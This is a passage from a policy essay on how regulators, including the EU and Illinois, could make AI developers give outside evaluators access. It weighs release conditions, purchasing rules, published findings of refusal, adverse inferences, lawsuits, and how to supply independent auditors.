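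A developer is also less likely to refuse access outright than to restrict it. It might hand over a summary of the results and say that the auditor doesn't reasonably need the rest, or let the auditor read 3,000 pages in a locked room without taking notes. Either approach would lower the chance of a penalty, because a court would have to decide whether the restrictions went too far. The EU regulation handles this better because it forbids technical or other constraints that seriously hinder an evaluation.

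If lawmakers can't make *p* × *F* large enough, they can still increase *L*.

### Making release depend on access

A regulator could forbid a developer from releasing a model until evaluators have the access they need. For most developers, this would be much worse than a fine. If our developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, it would earn about $27 million a day there. If a regulator ordered it to remove all its models from the EU, its lost revenue would equal the maximum fine after 55 days.

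A threat to block a new model is also more credible than a threat to recall an old one. Few people depend on a model that isn't out yet, but a recall could disrupt hospitals, schools and businesses that have built the model into their work, so a regulator might hesitate to order one over a missing log.

The main objection to this remedy is delay. If a regulator has to approve each evaluation before release, and only a few dozen people are qualified to do it, developers will have to queue. Users would wait longer for useful models, including ones that find and repair security flaws. Small companies would suffer most because they have less money to survive the wait. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also warns that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want remains very difficult. A rule that requires models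 to pass such an evaluation before release could block a safe model or approve a dangerous one.

Lawmakers could avoid much of this delay by making release depend on the developer giving access rather than on the evaluators finishing. The developer would connect its audit interface, an evaluator would run a short conformance test, and the regulator would have perhaps five working days to object. If understaffed evaluators then took three months, the developer could release the model before they finished. Some dangerous models would be released this way, but developers could no longer gain time by refusing access.

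Illinois could enforce audit access through an existing rule that bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The legislature could require the statement to include an auditor's confirmation that the developer provided the material the auditor requested. The $1,000 daily penalty would have to rise considerably.

This remedy would not work for models that a developer uses only internally, like the main model in the Hugging Face break-in. For those, the law would need to make access a condition of continued training or internal use, which would be harder to enforce because outsiders may not know the models exist.

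### Purchasing rules and public findings of refusal

Governments can refuse to buy from developers that don't give access, and can do so quickly and without proving that anyone broke the law. Losing a contract worth $100 million in profit would matter far more to our developer than a $3 million penalty.

But this depends on how much the government buys. A company that sells mainly to consumers could ignore the condition, and an agency might have no good alternative to the product it already uses. As with accessibility under Section 508, the agency would also need staff who could test the product on delivery.

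Publishing a finding of refusal would cost even less. The regulator would state what the evaluators requested, what they received, what the developer refused, and why. Customers, investors and insurers could then draw their own conclusions, and other evaluators would know which of the developer's claims nobody had checked. An Illinois auditor may already be able to publish some of this, but an auditor that wants to be hired again next year has a reason to leave it out, so the statement should be compulsory.

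A list of refusals could also be unfair to developers, because an evaluator might ask for far more than the audit needs and then portray a reasonable objection as obstruction. The regulator should publish the developer's reason next to the request and update the list if the developer later gives access.

It's hard to know how much customers would care. The Future of Life Institute has already named five companies for which it found no sign of outside testing before release, and it's unclear whether they lost any business as a result. A regulator's formal finding might influence customers more, particularly banks and hospitals that have to justify their choice of supplier.

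### Assuming the worst about what is missing

Courts sometimes assume that evidence a party has destroyed or hidden would have damaged its case. A regulator could treat withheld AI test results similarly. If our developer withheld the results of its cyberattack tests, the regulator would treat the model as capable of serious cyberattacks and require the appropriate safeguards.

This reduces the benefit of hiding a bad result, because the developer gets the same restrictions either way. It also gives developers with good results a reason to share them. Suppose three models have danger scores of 20, 50 and 80, and the regulator starts by treating any unexamined model as a 50, the average. The developer of the safest model gives access because a score of 20 earns lighter rules. The average of the other two is now 65, so the regulator treats each of them as a 65. The developer of the model that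 scores 50 then gives access too. Only the most dangerous model is left, and the regulator can infer that its developer is refusing access because the model is dangerous.

This reasoning works only if developers know their scores and can give access with little burden or risk. A developer may not understand its own model's risks, and one with a safe model may still refuse because it fears a leak. The regulator would then impose heavy restrictions on a harmless model, and its users would lose useful features for no benefit.

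Sometimes a developer can't produce the evidence. OpenAI, for example, had locked away the main model involved in the Hugging Face incident, and assuming the worst about that model would penalize OpenAI for a sensible precaution. The assumption also has to be limited to what the missing evidence would have tested. Missing cyberattack results are a reason to assume that a model can help with cyberattacks, but not that it discriminates against loan applicants.

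The EU applies a mild version of this idea to secrecy. If a developer claims a document is confidential but doesn't justify the claim by the deadline, the European Commission may treat the document as not confidential. A similar rule for access could let a developer overturn the assumption at any time by providing the evidence. A regulator would be safer starting with narrow questions for which it can easily define the worst answer, such as whether a filter was switched on.

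### Letting people sue

Private lawsuits would let others enforce the law when a regulator has too few staff or doesn't want to act. But the record of the Americans with Disabilities Act suggests that thousands of suits can produce many settlements without clear evidence that the suits lead to repairs.

Suing over refused access would probably also be hard because someone harmed by an AI model is unlikely to know that its developer refused to give an evaluator access. Even if they found out, they would have to show that the refusal contributed to the harm. In Illinois, they can't sue over a violation of the Act, though they keep any rights they have under other laws.

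Evaluators would be better placed to sue, because they know what they asked for and what they got. An evaluator could ask a court to order access, as a Berlin organisation did when X refused it data on the Hungarian election. This would not work well with hired auditors, who would rarely sue a customer, so the right to sue would have to belong to evaluators that the developer doesn't pay. The law would also need to limit who qualifies, or competitors could set up evaluation groups to get at each other's secrets.

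### Who would do the audits

All of these remedies depend on competent people to decide what access is necessary and to use it. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois requirements to significantly reduce the number of available auditors in the short term. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. The firm advises developers to start looking for an auditor now and suggests cybersecurity auditors could learn the work by 2028.

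Strict independence rules would make the shortage worse. Before the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider the expert's contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The most experienced evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, have recent agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic. The Commission can still appoint them, but developers may formally object. The Illinois Act doesn't define what counts as a "financial interest" in the developer, so it's unclear whether free API credits, like those METR used in its investigation at OpenAI, would disqualify an auditor.

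Looser rules would make auditors easier to find but would increase the risk of capture, where the people who oversee an industry come to serve it. The Illinois Act forbids payment that depends on the result, but a developer can still replace an auditor after a critical report, and losing one customer would matter to an auditor with only five or six possible ones. Stronger remedies would make this worse, because an auditor would face much more pressure over a report that could block a $200 million release than over one that could lead to a $3 million penalty.

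Illinois could reduce this pressure without new state funding. The Act already lets the state charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering it. If the legislature added the cost of audits to those fees, the state could choose and pay the auditors, and assign each developer a new one every few years. Developers would then have no say in whether to rehire an auditor who complained about missing material.
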